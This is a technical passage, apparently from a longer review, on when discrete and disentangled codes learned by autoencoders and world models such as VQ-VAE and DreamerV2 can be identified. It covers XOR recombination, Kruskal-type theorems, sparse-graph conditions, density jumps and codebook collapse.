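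With *d* coordinates of *K* values each, there are $K^d$ states and $(K^d)!$ codings. Only $d!\,(K!)^d$ of these are harmless reorderings and renamings, and their share shrinks very quickly as coordinates are added. Three bits allow 40,320 codings, of which 48 are harmless, so there are 840 different sets of coordinates. DreamerV2 has roughly 7 × 10^1168 harmless codings, but they are a tiny fraction of the total, which has about 7 × 10^49 digits.

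These totals assume that every combination of values occurs and that the decoder can produce any image from any code. A real agent visits only a small part of its code space, so the totals overstate the problem for any actual model.

With three or more bits, many of the alternatives are more complicated than an exclusive or. Only 28 of the 840 sets, including the intended one, can be built from the three facts with exclusive ors alone. For an example of the others, let the third fact, *c*, be that the light in the room is on. One valid code keeps *c* as its third coordinate and swaps the first two whenever the light is on. This code loses no information, but its first coordinate records the key when the light is off and the door when it is on.

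### When unequal frequencies help

A loss that measures only reconstruction is the same for all these codings, no matter how often each state occurs. The state frequencies can rule out some mixtures once the training objective also rewards independent coordinates.

Suppose the agent holds the key (*a* = 1) 80% of the time, the door is open (*b* = 1) 60% of the time, and the two facts are independent. When the agent has the key, *a* XOR *b* is 1 if the door is shut, which happens 40% of the time. When the agent doesn't have the key, *a* XOR *b* is 1 if the door is open, which happens 60% of the time. So *a* and *a* XOR *b* are dependent, and an objective that penalizes dependence gives the intended code a better score than the mixed one. If the door is open exactly half the time, both figures are 50%, and the factors in the mixed code are independent too.

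Yeredor (2010) proved a general version of this in *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields*. The paper considers independent sources whose values are the whole numbers from 0 to *P* − 1, where *P* is prime, and linear mixtures computed with remainders after division by *P*. For *P* = 2, the mixtures are exclusive ors. The sources are identifiable if and only if none of them takes all *P* values equally often. *Binary Independent Component Analysis with OR Mixtures* (2010) uses the toy world's mixed pair as an example of correlated variables, for the case where neither fact has probability ½.

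The size of the effect matters too, since a training objective has to weigh it against everything else in the loss. One way to measure it is by the number of bits needed to store a code. The cost depends on the prior, the distribution that the model assumes its codes follow. A factorised prior treats the coordinates as independent, and any dependence between them makes storage more expensive. A joint prior can learn the dependence and exploit it. With the probabilities 80% and 60%, the average costs are:

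| Coordinates | Factorised prior | Learned joint prior |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 1.69 bits | 1.69 bits |
| *a* and *a* XOR *b* | 1.71 bits | 1.69 bits |
| *b* and *a* XOR *b* | 1.96 bits | 1.69 bits |

The intended code scores best under a factorised prior, but it beats the first mixture by only about 0.02 bits. A slightly better reconstruction elsewhere could easily outweigh that difference.

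A learned joint prior gives independent factors no advantage over mixed ones, because the penalty depends only on how common the states are, and renaming them doesn't change that. The original VQ-VAE doesn't favour independence either. Its prior is uniform while the codes are being learned, so the penalty is the same for every code, and a separate network learns the dependencies between codes afterwards. The Dreamer agents are an intermediate case. Their world model predicts a separate distribution for each of the 32 variables from the memory, so it favours variables that are independent once the memory is known.

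Skewed frequencies are also not enough to rule out mixed codes when mixtures may be nonlinear. Suppose a code swaps the key and the door when the light is on, and both facts have probability 80%, independently of each other and of the light. The first and second coordinates are then each 1 in 80% of cases, whether the light is on or off. All three coordinates are independent, even though the code is mixed and neither the key nor the door has probability ½. Methods in this field depend heavily on assumptions about how sources mix. *Generalized Independent Component Analysis Over Finite Alphabets* (2015) lists the assumed mixing model among the main differences between existing methods.

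Requiring independent factors can even select the wrong code, because real facts are often correlated. For example, let *a* be 1 when the agent has the key and *b* be 1 when the door is open. Suppose the agent has the key half the time, and the door is open in 80% of the states with the key and 20% of those without it. Then *a* and *b* are dependent. But *a* XOR *b* is 1 in 20% of states with or without the key, so it is independent of *a*, and by the same reasoning it is independent of *b*. A method that requires independence would therefore accept either *a* or *b* paired with *a* XOR *b*, and reject the pair we wanted, *a* and *b*.

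### The experiments of 2019

Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments with variational autoencoders (VAEs), whose encoders output a bell curve for each coordinate rather than a single number. A VAE's loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for bell curves that differ from a factorised normal prior. The best-known variant, the β-VAE, multiplies that penalty by a factor β. The researchers compared six VAE variants designed to encourage disentanglement on seven data sets of simple images with known factors. They used six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination, training more than 12,000 models in total. They then scored the models with six measures of disentanglement, all of which require the true factors.

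The methods largely achieved the independence they were designed to produce. Codes drawn at random from the encoder's bell curves had nearly uncorrelated coordinates, and a stronger penalty generally reduced the correlation further. However, the centres of the bell curves, which researchers usually take as the representation, mostly became more correlated as the penalty grew. Disentanglement scores still varied widely between runs of the same method, and a run with a good seed often scored higher than a run with a bad seed even when its penalty strength was worse.

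On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41%, the largest single contribution, came from the seed, which no one can choose in advance. The paper concludes that the seed and the penalty strength matter more than the method. That is true of the two combined, but penalty strength added only 22 percentage points to what the method explained.

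This would matter less if one could recognize the good runs, but the researchers found no reliable way to do so without labels. Reconstruction error and other label-free quantities showed no clear relation to disentanglement. The researchers also took the settings that scored best on one data set and applied them to another, with a different seed. By the same measure of disentanglement, the resulting model was at least as good as a randomly chosen one in only 59.3% of trials. Even on the same data set, the figure was 80.7%.

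*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to over 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusions. But *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021) reports that labels for about 0.01% to 0.5% of the data, even imprecise ones, were enough to train and select disentangled models on seven data sets.

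The results of these experiments are consistent with the theorem but don't follow from it. The theorem shows that the data don't determine the coordinates if the model is flexible enough. It doesn't predict how often training will find the right ones, and some of the VAEs scored well.

### Are real data and networks arbitrary?

The main objection to the impossibility result is that it allows any generating process and any decoder. Real pictures have structure, and real networks learn some functions far more easily than others, so training may never find the mixing function $f$ even though it exists mathematically. Locatello and colleagues accept this and conclude that learning without labels needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and that the preferred solutions have to match how the data arose.

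VAEs have an unintended bias of this kind. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) still described the reason β-VAE coordinates line up with human concepts as unknown. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this alignment to a computational shortcut. Encoders usually add noise to each coordinate separately, so the noise is uncorrelated across coordinates. If the encoder could produce correlated noise, the loss would stay the same under any rotation of the code, but the shortcut breaks this symmetry.

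In effect, the encoder has a limited amount of precision to divide among its coordinates. If one coordinate has a large effect on the picture and another a small one, the encoder can give most of the precision to the first and let the second be noisy. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives both coordinates fairly large effects, so neither can be noisy without spoiling the picture. In a small example by Rolínek and colleagues, such a rotation more than doubles the lowest achievable error from noise, from 24.5 to 52.4. The VAE therefore favours coordinates whose effects on the picture are perpendicular to each other and differ in size. Locally, these coordinates follow the directions given by principal component analysis (PCA), a classical method for finding the directions in which data vary most.

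The paper tests the explanation by allowing the noise to be correlated. On dSprites, a data set of simple shapes, this lowered a β-VAE's disentanglement score from 0.33 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. On a synthetic data set with two factors and a linear decoder, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.71. This is good evidence that uncorrelated noise causes the alignment.

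The alignment can fail because variance in pixels need not correspond to human concepts, and if two factors contribute equally to that variance, PCA does not single out their axes. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, used this to test the leading VAE-based methods. They slightly transformed each image in standard data sets, which left all the factors intact but changed the variance a little. The VAE-based methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a method not based on VAEs did as well as before. The earlier successes therefore depended a good deal on a chance match between the VAE's bias and the benchmarks.

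A similar pressure can act on discrete codes if the encoder draws them at random, as in DreamerV2. Suppose again that the door changes 400 pixels by one unit each and the key changes 4 others, and let each bit be wrong with the same small probability ε. In the intended code, a wrong bit affects only one object, and the expected squared error is about 404ε. With *a* and *a* XOR *b*, an error in the first bit affects both objects, and the total is about 804ε. With *b* and *a* XOR *b*, it is about 408ε. Replacing the door's coordinate with the XOR therefore nearly doubles the expected error, while replacing the key's barely raises it. This pressure disappears if the encoder becomes certain of its choices, and it never arises in a VQ-VAE, which picks the nearest entry.

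*When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, by Horan, Richardson and Weiss, gives a different reply, based on the geometry of the data. It proves that one can recover the factors without labels if they are not normally distributed and the map from factors to data is a local isometry, meaning that small steps of equal length in the space of factors produce equally large changes in the data, whatever their direction. Distances in the data then determine the factors up to a rotation, which linear ICA can find. The function $f$ from the impossibility theorem generally stretches some directions and compresses others, so mixing the factors with it would violate the isometry condition.

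In experiments by Horan and colleagues, a method that looks directly for local isometry and non-normality consistently found the correct factors, while ordinary deep autoencoders did not. So helpful structure in the data is not enough unless the learning method uses it.

The assumption that the map preserves distances also depends on the units of each factor, and there is no natural way to convert degrees of rotation into shades of colour. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* partly addresses this problem by showing that a map close to a local isometry still determines the factors up to a linear transformation and small errors. The condition has no direct meaning for yes-or-no facts, because there are no small steps between a shut door and an open one.

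Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) ran the most relevant test for discrete codes in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*. Their quantised-latent autoencoder (QLAE) gives each coordinate its own small codebook of ten numbers, instead of using one codebook of long vectors. The model must build each code from a few values, which should encourage the decoder to treat each value consistently. They also use unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large network weights that favours simple functions. They hope that the simplest map from such an organised code to the pictures is the true one, or close to it.

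They scored the models for modularity, which is 1 if each coordinate carries information about only one factor:

| Data set | Plain autoencoder | β-VAE | VQ-VAE | QLAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

QLAE's average fell from 0.76 to 0.63 without weight decay, and to 0.68 when all coordinates shared one codebook.

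The high score on Shapes3D is hard to explain by independence. The data set contains every combination of its factor values exactly once, so the frequencies of the combinations don't help identify the factors. The score has to come from the pictures and the architecture. This is the best evidence that networks learn the factors better than the counting argument, though correct, would suggest.

However, the score was lowest on MPI3D, the only one of the four data sets recorded with a real robot. The researchers also picked each method's best-performing settings before the final runs, apparently using the true factors. They acknowledge that their method may be tailored to benchmarks with discrete factors and almost no noise, and that they don't understand why it works so well.

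The modularity score can fail to detect recombination because it compares one coordinate with one factor at a time. In the toy world with probabilities of 80% and 60%, the code consisting of *a* and *a* XOR *b* has a modularity of 0.91. The agent usually holds the key, so *a* XOR *b* is usually the opposite of "door open", and the exceptions barely lower the score. If all four states are equally common, *a* XOR *b* carries no information about either fact alone, so its contribution to the score is undefined. Hsu and colleagues also measure explicitness, or how well a linear model can predict each factor from the whole code. On MPI3D, QLAE's explicitness was 0.63, below the plain autoencoder's 0.72.

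The toy world suggests why a preference for simple decoders might work. If the key and the door occupy different pixels, a decoder that receives *a* and *b* can draw the scene by adding a key when *a* is 1 and an open door when *b* is 1. A decoder that receives *a* and *a* XOR *b* must first compute *b*, which is not a weighted sum of its two inputs. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) develops formal guarantees from this idea, using assumptions about how factors produce the data rather than how often they occur.

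But the simplest decoder depends on what the pictures show. Suppose the door looks the same whether it is open or shut, and a lamp above it lights up when exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1. The pictures still distinguish all four states. The simplest decoder now draws a key when *a* is 1 and a lit lamp when *a* XOR *b* is 1, so choosing the code with the simplest decoder now gives the mixed code.

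## Which assumptions make discrete codes recoverable?

A preference for simple decoders recovers the key and the door in some worlds and a mixture of them in others. To know in advance which code training will find, we need assumptions about how the data arose. Several theorems give guarantees under such assumptions for data without time order, actions or rewards. They all assume that the learner has unlimited data and a model from the right class that fits the data perfectly.

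### Three views of one hidden category

Data on symptoms A and B could not distinguish the two models of the patients, although the models have different symptom rates. In the first model, the rate of each symptom differs between the groups by 60 percentage points. In the second, the rate of A differs by 40 points and the rate of B by 90. Data on a third symptom, C, resolve the ambiguity if C occurs independently of A and B within each group.

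Let $\delta_A$ be the difference between the groups in the rate of A, and define $\delta_B$ and $\delta_C$ in the same way. For equally large groups, the covariance of A and B is $\delta_A\delta_B/4$, and the other pairs follow the same rule. Solving the three equations gives

$$\delta_A^2 = \frac{4\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)\,\mathrm{cov}(A,C)}{\mathrm{cov}(B,C)}.$$

Suppose every pair of symptoms has a covariance of 0.09. Then $\delta_A^2$ = 0.36, and the rates of A differ by 60 percentage points, as in the first model. The second model can't match these data, because $\delta_C$ would have to be 0.9 to give the covariance of A and C but 0.4 to give that of B and C. The covariances don't determine the sign of $\delta_A$, but reversing it reverses the other two signs as well, which only swaps the names of the groups. If the group sizes are unknown too, the share of patients with all three symptoms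 determines them.

Joseph Kruskal proved a general version in 1977. Let *h* be a hidden category with *r* possible states, and let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be three observations, or "views", that are independent once we know *h*. Their joint distribution is a three-way table,

$$P(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\sum_{h=1}^{r} P(h)\,P(x_1|h)\,P(x_2|h)\,P(x_3|h).$$

Each view has a matrix whose rows are its distributions in the *r* states. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number *k* such that every set of *k* rows is linearly independent. If the Kruskal ranks for the three views add up to at least 2*r* + 2, the table determines the frequency of every state and the distributions within it, but not the states' names. With two views, the table is an ordinary matrix, and many different combinations of frequencies and distributions generally produce the same matrix.

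For two groups of patients, the ranks have to add up to 6, which happens when every symptom has different rates in the two groups. The key-and-door world has four states and needs a total of 10, but three yes-or-no views reach at most 6. Elizabeth Allman, Catherine Matias and John Rhodes solve this in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* by treating several features as one view. Two yes-or-no features together have four possible values, so they can have rank 4, and five features are enough (4 + 4 + 2 = 10). In general, $2\lceil \log_2 r\rceil + 1$ yes-or-no features are enough for *r* states, or 19 features for 512 states. This guarantee is called generic identifiability because it holds for almost all parameter values, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume.

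Pictures usually have enough features, but the independence assumption is a problem. When the agent in the toy world moves, many pixels change together although the key and the door stay the same, so the pixels are dependent within each of the four states. A model that assumes independence will need extra categories for the agent's position, which splits the states. Three cameras wouldn't help, because all three would show the agent in the same place.

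Even where Kruskal's theorem applies, it recovers a single index without coordinates, so it can't rule out recombination.

### Limiting what each coordinate can influence

In *Deep Discrete Encoders*, Lee and Gu (2025) recover separate coordinates by restricting which observations each one affects. Their model has one or more layers of hidden binary variables, and each variable directly affects only some of the variables or observations in the layer below. Given the layer above, the items in a layer are independent of one another, and each depends on a weighted sum of the variables that directly affect it.

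A "pure child" of a hidden variable has no other parent. The main theorem assumes that the number of variables is known, that every hidden variable has two pure children, and that the remaining items distinguish any two combinations of hidden values. A third pure child for each variable is enough to meet the last condition. The theorem also requires the weights on each variable's outgoing arrows to have a positive sum, which rules out swaps of 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, the data determine the weights and the arrows, except for the order of the variables within each layer.

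Kruskal's condition explains why two pure children per hidden bit and a remainder suffice. *K* hidden bits have $2^K$ states. One pure child of each bit forms the first view, the other pure children form the second, and everything else forms the third. The first two views each have rank $2^K$, and the third has rank at least 2 because no two states give it the same distribution. The ranks therefore sum to at least $2 \cdot 2^K + 2$, the minimum Kruskal's condition requires. This rules out recombined codes, because the door's pixels can't depend on a weighted sum of *a* and *a* XOR *b*. Once the theorem has fixed the distribution of the lowest hidden layer, the same argument applies to the layer above it.

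Generic identifiability does not require pure children. Each variable needs at least three children, and the items must include two disjoint sets, each containing a different child for every variable.

Lee and Gu simulated data with 486 observed variables and five hidden layers, and found that the graph became harder to recover with each deeper layer. With 16,000 samples, they recovered 100% of the entries in the lowest layer's graph, 98% in the next, then 92%, 74% and 64%. Random guessing would get 50% right, so the deepest structure was barely learnable with this much data, even though it was identifiable.

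They also fitted a two-layer model to 20,679 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 3. A decision tree using only the model's seven hidden bits classified 92.6% of test images correctly, compared with 92.0% for a variational autoencoder. This shows that the code as a whole carries information about the digits, but not that the bits are the true factors, which are unknown for handwriting. The assumptions are doubtful here too, since neighbouring pixels are unlikely to be independent given seven bits.

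A second application used 5,883 newsgroup posts and eight lower-level topics. The model predicted held-out words better than two rival topic models of the same size, with a perplexity (lower is better) of 398 against 499 and 512. A much larger rival reached 232. No two topics shared a representative word, but the researchers guaranteed this by choosing words whose weight was higher for one topic than for any other. The code merged baseball and hockey into one topic, "sports", although the held-out labels separate them.

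### What remains when coordinates interact

*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) drops the weighted-sum assumption. An observation may depend on any interaction of its parents, and the hidden variables may cause one another. Exclusive ors are then possible, so restrictions on the arrows have to rule out recombining the hidden variables. The crucial restriction is the subset condition, under which no hidden variable may influence everything that another one influences.

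Suppose some pixels depend only on the key (*a*) and others only on the door (*b*). If we replace *b* with *c* = *a* XOR *b*, the key's pixels still depend on *a* alone, but the door's pixels now depend on both *a* and *c*, because *b* = *a* XOR *c*. Every pixel that *c* influences is therefore also influenced by *a*, so the subset condition excludes the new code.

The theorem also requires every combination of hidden values to occur, and every hidden variable to have three children arranged as in the generic version of the earlier result. For almost all parameter values, a Kruskal-type argument then leaves only the $(2^K)!$ ways of renaming the states. The subset condition reduces these to the $2^K K!$ that reorder coordinates and swap 0 and 1 within individual coordinates.

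These last ambiguities remain because reordering the coordinates reorders the arrows with them, and renaming the values of one coordinate doesn't change any arrow. Zhang and colleagues remove the value swaps by also assuming that each observation's predicted value is higher when all its parents are 1 than in any other case. This is a strong assumption for pictures, because opening a door usually makes some pixels brighter and others darker. If the parents' effects are additive, a positive sum of weights is enough, and the theorem holds without the subset condition.

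A corollary covers coordinates with more than two values. It assumes that, apart from noise, each observation takes a different value for every combination of values of its parents in the graph. By the subset condition, no other variable influences all the observations that the key influences, so the key is the only variable that can be determined from every one of them. Any permitted recoding can therefore only reorder the coordinates and rename the values within each.

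Without the subset condition, the guarantee can fail across a whole region of parameter values, not just at a few exceptional ones. Zhang and colleagues construct a model with four hidden variables and twelve observations whose parameters are non-identifiable across such a region. The model meets all the other requirements, but one hidden variable influences everything that another influences.

The subset condition can also favour the wrong code, as it does in the lamp world, where only a lamp showing *a* XOR *b* reveals the door's state. The key influences both its own pixels and the lamp, while the door influences only the lamp, so the true facts violate the condition. The mixed code satisfies it.

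The method worked well in tests when its assumptions held and the observations were informative. With five hidden variables in a chain, it averaged 0.38 errors in the graph from 1,000 samples and made none from 10,000. An earlier method by Bohdan Kivva and colleagues, which first clusters the observations, made about 22 to 24 errors. In a harder test with 13 hidden variables, 81 arrows and 7,000 samples, the method made about one error when the observations were normally distributed, but 14 when they were yes-or-no values.

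The researchers also generated 10,000 images of balls on a seesaw, each described by four binary facts. The first two are whether a ball is present at each of two places on the right. The third is whether the ball on the left is up, and the fourth is whether another ball behind it is visible. The ball behind is never visible when the left one is down, so some combinations never occur and the method's theorem doesn't cover this case. The method still recovered the causal graph exactly, and each learned coordinate mainly affected the expected part of the image. However, it was given the number of facts, and preprocessing had removed everything except the balls.

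A third test used the response times of 620 American students on 29 mathematics questions. It is less relevant to recovering codes, because the researchers specified in the model which of seven skills each question required.

### Independent facts and unequal frequencies

Independence can identify the facts without a sparse graph if the pictures already reveal which state the world is in. With the earlier probabilities of 80% for the key and 60% for the open door, the four states have these frequencies:

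- key, door open: 48%
- key, door shut: 32%
- no key, door open: 12%
- no key, door shut: 8%

In any code with independent bits, the second most common state differs from the most common one in a single bit, because changing another bit as well would make it rarer. So the first two states on the list differ in one bit. The third most common state, at 12%, must differ from the first in the other bit. The fourth state must then differ from the first in both bits, which determines the code up to the order of the bits and the naming of their values.

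The same reasoning works for any number of independent bits if no two states are equally common. We list the states by frequency and find one new bit at a time. If some states are equally common, the reasoning can fail, as it does for the code that swaps two equally probable facts whenever the light is on.

Yeredor's theorem needs less, but it assumes the mixture is built from exclusive ors. Amichai Painsky, Saharon Rosset and Meir Feder drop that assumption in *Generalized Independent Component Analysis Over Finite Alphabets*. They search all one-to-one recodings for the one whose coordinates are closest to independent, which is computationally hard. Their method optimizes independence, so it need not find the intended code when the real facts are correlated.

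### A continuous layer between code and picture

Many generative models have continuous coordinates between the discrete code and the picture. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, study models of the form

$$U \to Z \to X, \qquad X = f(Z) + \varepsilon .$$

The hidden code *U* selects a normal distribution, the model draws a continuous vector *Z* from it, and the decoder *f* turns *Z* into an observation with noise from a known distribution. Over all codes, *Z* follows a mixture of normal distributions. The decoder must be piecewise affine, meaning its domain splits into regions, and within each region it is a linear map plus a constant. Common networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, have this form.

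Together, these assumptions let the data determine the distribution of *Z* up to an affine map, as long as *f* is one-to-one somewhere and doesn't flatten large regions to a point. Within a region where *f* is affine, the noiseless data are a stretched and shifted copy of a piece of the mixture. The density of a normal mixture is so smooth that its values on a small piece determine it everywhere. The result can fail if *f* folds the space. For example, if *f* is the absolute value, equal mixtures centred at −2, −1 and 3 and at −2, 1 and 3 give the same data when their spreads are equal.

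An affine map can still mix the coordinates of *Z*. The theorem excludes this by also assuming that the coordinates are independent for each value of *U*, and that for some two values of *U*, the ratio between their variances is different in every coordinate. For example, the variances might be 1 and 1 for one value, and 4 and 1 for the other. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees leaves the first distribution round but tilts the second, which makes its coordinates dependent. Under these assumptions, the coordinates are determined up to reordering, rescaling and shifting. If *f* is also continuous and one-to-one, the data determine *f* up to an affine map.

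These results concern the continuous vector. If *U* is a single index, the data also determine its distribution and which cloud belongs to which value, without the variance condition. If *U* is a list, recovering its coordinates takes an extra condition with three parts:

- Any group of coordinates of *Z* must have a different distribution for each setting of the discrete variables that affect it.
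- The list must be as long as possible, because two variables can always merge into one without changing the data.
- No discrete variable may affect every coordinate of *Z* that another one affects.

The last part is the subset condition applied to *Z* instead of the pixels. Without it, a model might correctly find four clouds in the key-and-door world but couldn't determine which pairs of clouds share the key.

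Kivva and colleagues trained a related model ten times on handwritten digits. Across runs, matched coordinates of the continuous vectors had an average correlation of about 0.7, which rose above 0.9 after linear alignment. Training was therefore fairly stable, but single coordinates were less reproducible than the space as a whole. The test didn't check the discrete variables.

Earlier guarantees of this kind required an observed auxiliary variable *u*, such as a class label or the source of a recording. Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved the best-known one in 2020 for a continuous *Z* whose coordinates are independent given *u*. The distribution of *Z* has to change enough with *u*, which requires more values of *u* than *Z* has coordinates. The coordinates are then recoverable up to certain transformations that may be nonlinear. It is easy to check whether *u* is available, but the independence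 assumption is about hidden variables. Using *u* also gives the method information that is missing when a code is learned from pictures alone.

### Jumps that survive distortion

In *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) allow a much more general decoder but recover less about each factor. They assume that the probability density of the continuous factors has jumps. For example, pictures might suddenly become more common once the brightness exceeds 0.5, wherever the agent stands, and once the agent's position exceeds 0.3, whatever the brightness. The jumps then form straight lines parallel to the axes, and these lines divide the space of factors into a grid of cells.

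The decoder may be any diffeomorphism, that is, a smooth invertible map with a smooth inverse. If such a map *h* takes **z** to **z**′, the densities satisfy

$$p_{Z'}(\mathbf{z}') = \frac{p_Z(\mathbf{z})}{|\det J_h(\mathbf{z})|},$$

where $J_h$ is the matrix of derivatives of *h*. Its determinant varies continuously and is never zero, so the map can neither create nor remove a jump. It can only bend the lines. The learner looks for another smooth map that makes them straight and parallel to the axes again. The theorem says that any such map recovers the correct cells, except that the factors may change order and each may run backwards. The grid needs at least one line across each axis, and for each axis it needs a line that crosses all the lines belonging to the other axes.

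The new theorem doesn't require the factors to be independent. Even when they are, it doesn't contradict the impossibility result for continuous factors. The mixing function in that result replaces each factor with its percentile, and this mapping has a kink wherever the factor's density jumps. The new theorem covers only smooth mixing functions, so it excludes this one.

Within a cell, the factors may still be mixed. The theorem recovers codes that are coarse versions of continuous factors, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues stress that it doesn't cover factors that are discrete to begin with. A finite sample also never shows a true jump. The researchers found grid-like patterns of sharp changes in data on the size of exoplanets and the brightness of their stars, but their experiments used only linear decoders.

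A follow-up paper, *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025), extends the idea to nonlinear decoders with a method called Cliff. Cliff estimates the density of the learned factors by placing a small bell curve on each data point, so jumps in the density appear as steep slopes. One part of the training loss rewards each factor for concentrating its steep slopes in a few places. A second part takes pairs of factors and rewards one factor's slopes for staying in the same place when the other factor changes. A third prevents degenerate solutions, such as putting all the data at one point. Barin Pacela and colleagues report that Cliff beat the baselines on all the disentanglement benchmarks they tried.

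The theorem doesn't guarantee this success. A smooth map can't create a jump, but it can make a gentle slope steep, so an apparent jump in an estimated density may come from the learned map.

### How the assumptions compare

| Route | What the data must be like | What remains arbitrary | What one can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three views (Kruskal; Allman, Matias and Rhodes) | Views independent within each category, with enough variety between categories | Names of the categories | Two views whose joint table has rank above *r* refute a model with *r* categories |
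| Sparse graph, additive effects (Lee and Gu) | Enough separate children for each hidden bit | Order of the bits | The fitted graph, if the model fits |
| Sparse graph, interactions (Zhang and colleagues) | The same, plus the subset condition | Order of the coordinates, and names of their values unless their direction is fixed | The fitted graph, if the model fits |
| Independent bits | States visible, facts independent, no two states equally common | Order of the bits and names of their values | State frequencies, but not whether the real facts are independent |
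| Normal mixture, piecewise-affine decoder (Kivva and colleagues) | The subset condition and two others if the code is a list | Order of the discrete variables and names of their values | The decoder's form in the model, but not in the world |
| Density jumps (Barin-Pacela and colleagues) | Jumps at fixed values of each factor | Order and direction of the factors, and everything within a cell | Sharp changes in the data, but not true jumps |

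None of the tests in the last column is complete, because the assumptions are about hidden variables. A fitted graph that satisfies the subset condition is weak evidence that the true graph does too, since the mixed code in the lamp world would pass the same test.

### Does a vector-quantised autoencoder meet any of these conditions?

A VQ-VAE with one index per picture comes closest to an identifiable model. Its squared-error loss corresponds to a model in which each picture is one of *K* decoder outputs plus independent normal noise on every pixel. The data are then a mixture of *K* spherical normal distributions, which by classical results is identifiable up to the names of its components. If the world produced four pictures with a little noise, the grouping would not be arbitrary. However, this guarantee applies to the mixture model, whereas a VQ-VAE assigns each picture entirely to its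 nearest codebook entry, which can shift the groups when the distributions overlap. Real pictures also vary in many ways besides noise, and a moving agent is enough to violate the assumption.

A standard VQ-VAE represents a picture as a grid of indices, and its convolutional decoder lets each index affect only a patch of the picture. This resembles a sparse graph and may stop distant parts of the grid from exchanging information. But it separates locations rather than concepts, so the same indices may describe both the key and the door if they are in the same patch. Where patches overlap, the decoder can combine neighbouring indices in any way, and training doesn't reward the decoder for keeping their effects separate.

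The other results don't apply to VQ-VAEs either. The theorem by Kivva and colleagues uses the shape of the normal clouds, but a VQ-VAE's decoder receives only the codebook vectors, which are isolated points. A piecewise-affine map can move a finite set of points almost anywhere, so their positions carry no comparable information. The density-jump theorem requires boundaries that lie on jumps in the density and run parallel to the axes, but the boundaries between codebook entries lie halfway between neighbouring vectors and can run in any direction. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that earlier work on quantised representations, including the original VQ-VAE, had no supporting identifiability theory.

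The Dreamer agents' separate categorical variables look more like the coordinates in the sparse-graph theorems. For 32 variables with 32 classes each, the version for coordinates with several ordered values requires at least 321 observations, far fewer than the pixels in a typical image. But Dreamer's decoder can use every variable for every pixel, and it also takes the agent's memory as input. None of the theorems above covers this design or a standard VQ-VAE with several indices. The sparse-graph theorems also require every combination of code values to occur, whereas a trained VQ-VAE may leave much of its codebook unused.

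## What does codebook collapse do to the meaning of a code?

Codebook collapse is a training failure that leaves most entries of a codebook unused. *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026), a paper on vehicles that share compressed sensor data, reports an extreme case in which only four of 1,024 entries were receiving significant updates by the eleventh pass through the training data. An unused entry stands for nothing, which is harmless in itself, but the remaining entries have to cover all the inputs, which affects what each of them can mean.

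### How entries fall out of use

Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, trace collapse to a difference in how the encoder and the codebook learn. Each training step uses a small batch of pictures:

1. The encoder turns every picture in the batch into a vector, and the model finds the nearest codebook entry.
2. The codebook term of the loss moves the selected entries towards these vectors. All other entries stay where they are.
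3. The reconstruction error changes the encoder's weights. Since all pictures pass through the same weights, the vectors of pictures outside the batch move as well.
4. Some of those vectors are now nearest to a different entry. If this happens to every picture that used to select entry 17, no picture selects it any more.
5. Entry 17 stops receiving updates. The encoder keeps changing, so the entry tends to fall further behind.

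If the encoder's outputs are a cloud of points drifting to the right, and the codebook entries start out scattered through it, then once the cloud has moved far enough, the nearest entry to every point is one of the rightmost. Only those entries are updated, so they follow the cloud while the rest stay where they are.

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *NSVQ*, argue that this process can amplify itself. With fewer live entries, the distance between an encoder output $z_e$ and its nearest entry $e_k$ grows. The straight-through gradient is the gradient at $e_k$, applied as if it belonged to $z_e$. Its error is roughly

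$$J^{T} H\,(e_k - z_e),$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the encoder's output with respect to its weights, and $H$ describes the curvature of the decoder's loss. A larger distance therefore makes the encoder's updates less accurate, which can make the encoder drift more and strand more entries.

One experiment tested whether encoder drift causes codebook collapse by varying the encoder's learning rate from a tenth to ten times its normal value. In models with no method for keeping unused entries close to the encoder's outputs, a faster encoder drifted more, codebook usage collapsed and the reconstructions became much worse. An excessive learning rate could ruin training for other reasons, but models with such a method coped with the same rates. This is good evidence that drift can cause collapse.

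### Measuring collapse

Usage is the share of codebook entries that at least one input selects. Perplexity also takes into account how often inputs select them. If $p_k$ is the share of inputs with code *k*, the perplexity is

$$C = \exp\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k\Big),$$

the exponential of the entropy of the code frequencies. It equals *K* if all *K* codes are equally common, so Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026), in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, interpret it as the effective number of active codes.

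If a codebook has eight entries and four of them each cover a quarter of the inputs, usage is 50% and perplexity is 4. If instead one entry covers 93% of the inputs and the other seven cover 1% each, the codebook has nearly collapsed. This shows in the perplexity, which is only 1.5, but not in the usage, which is 100%.

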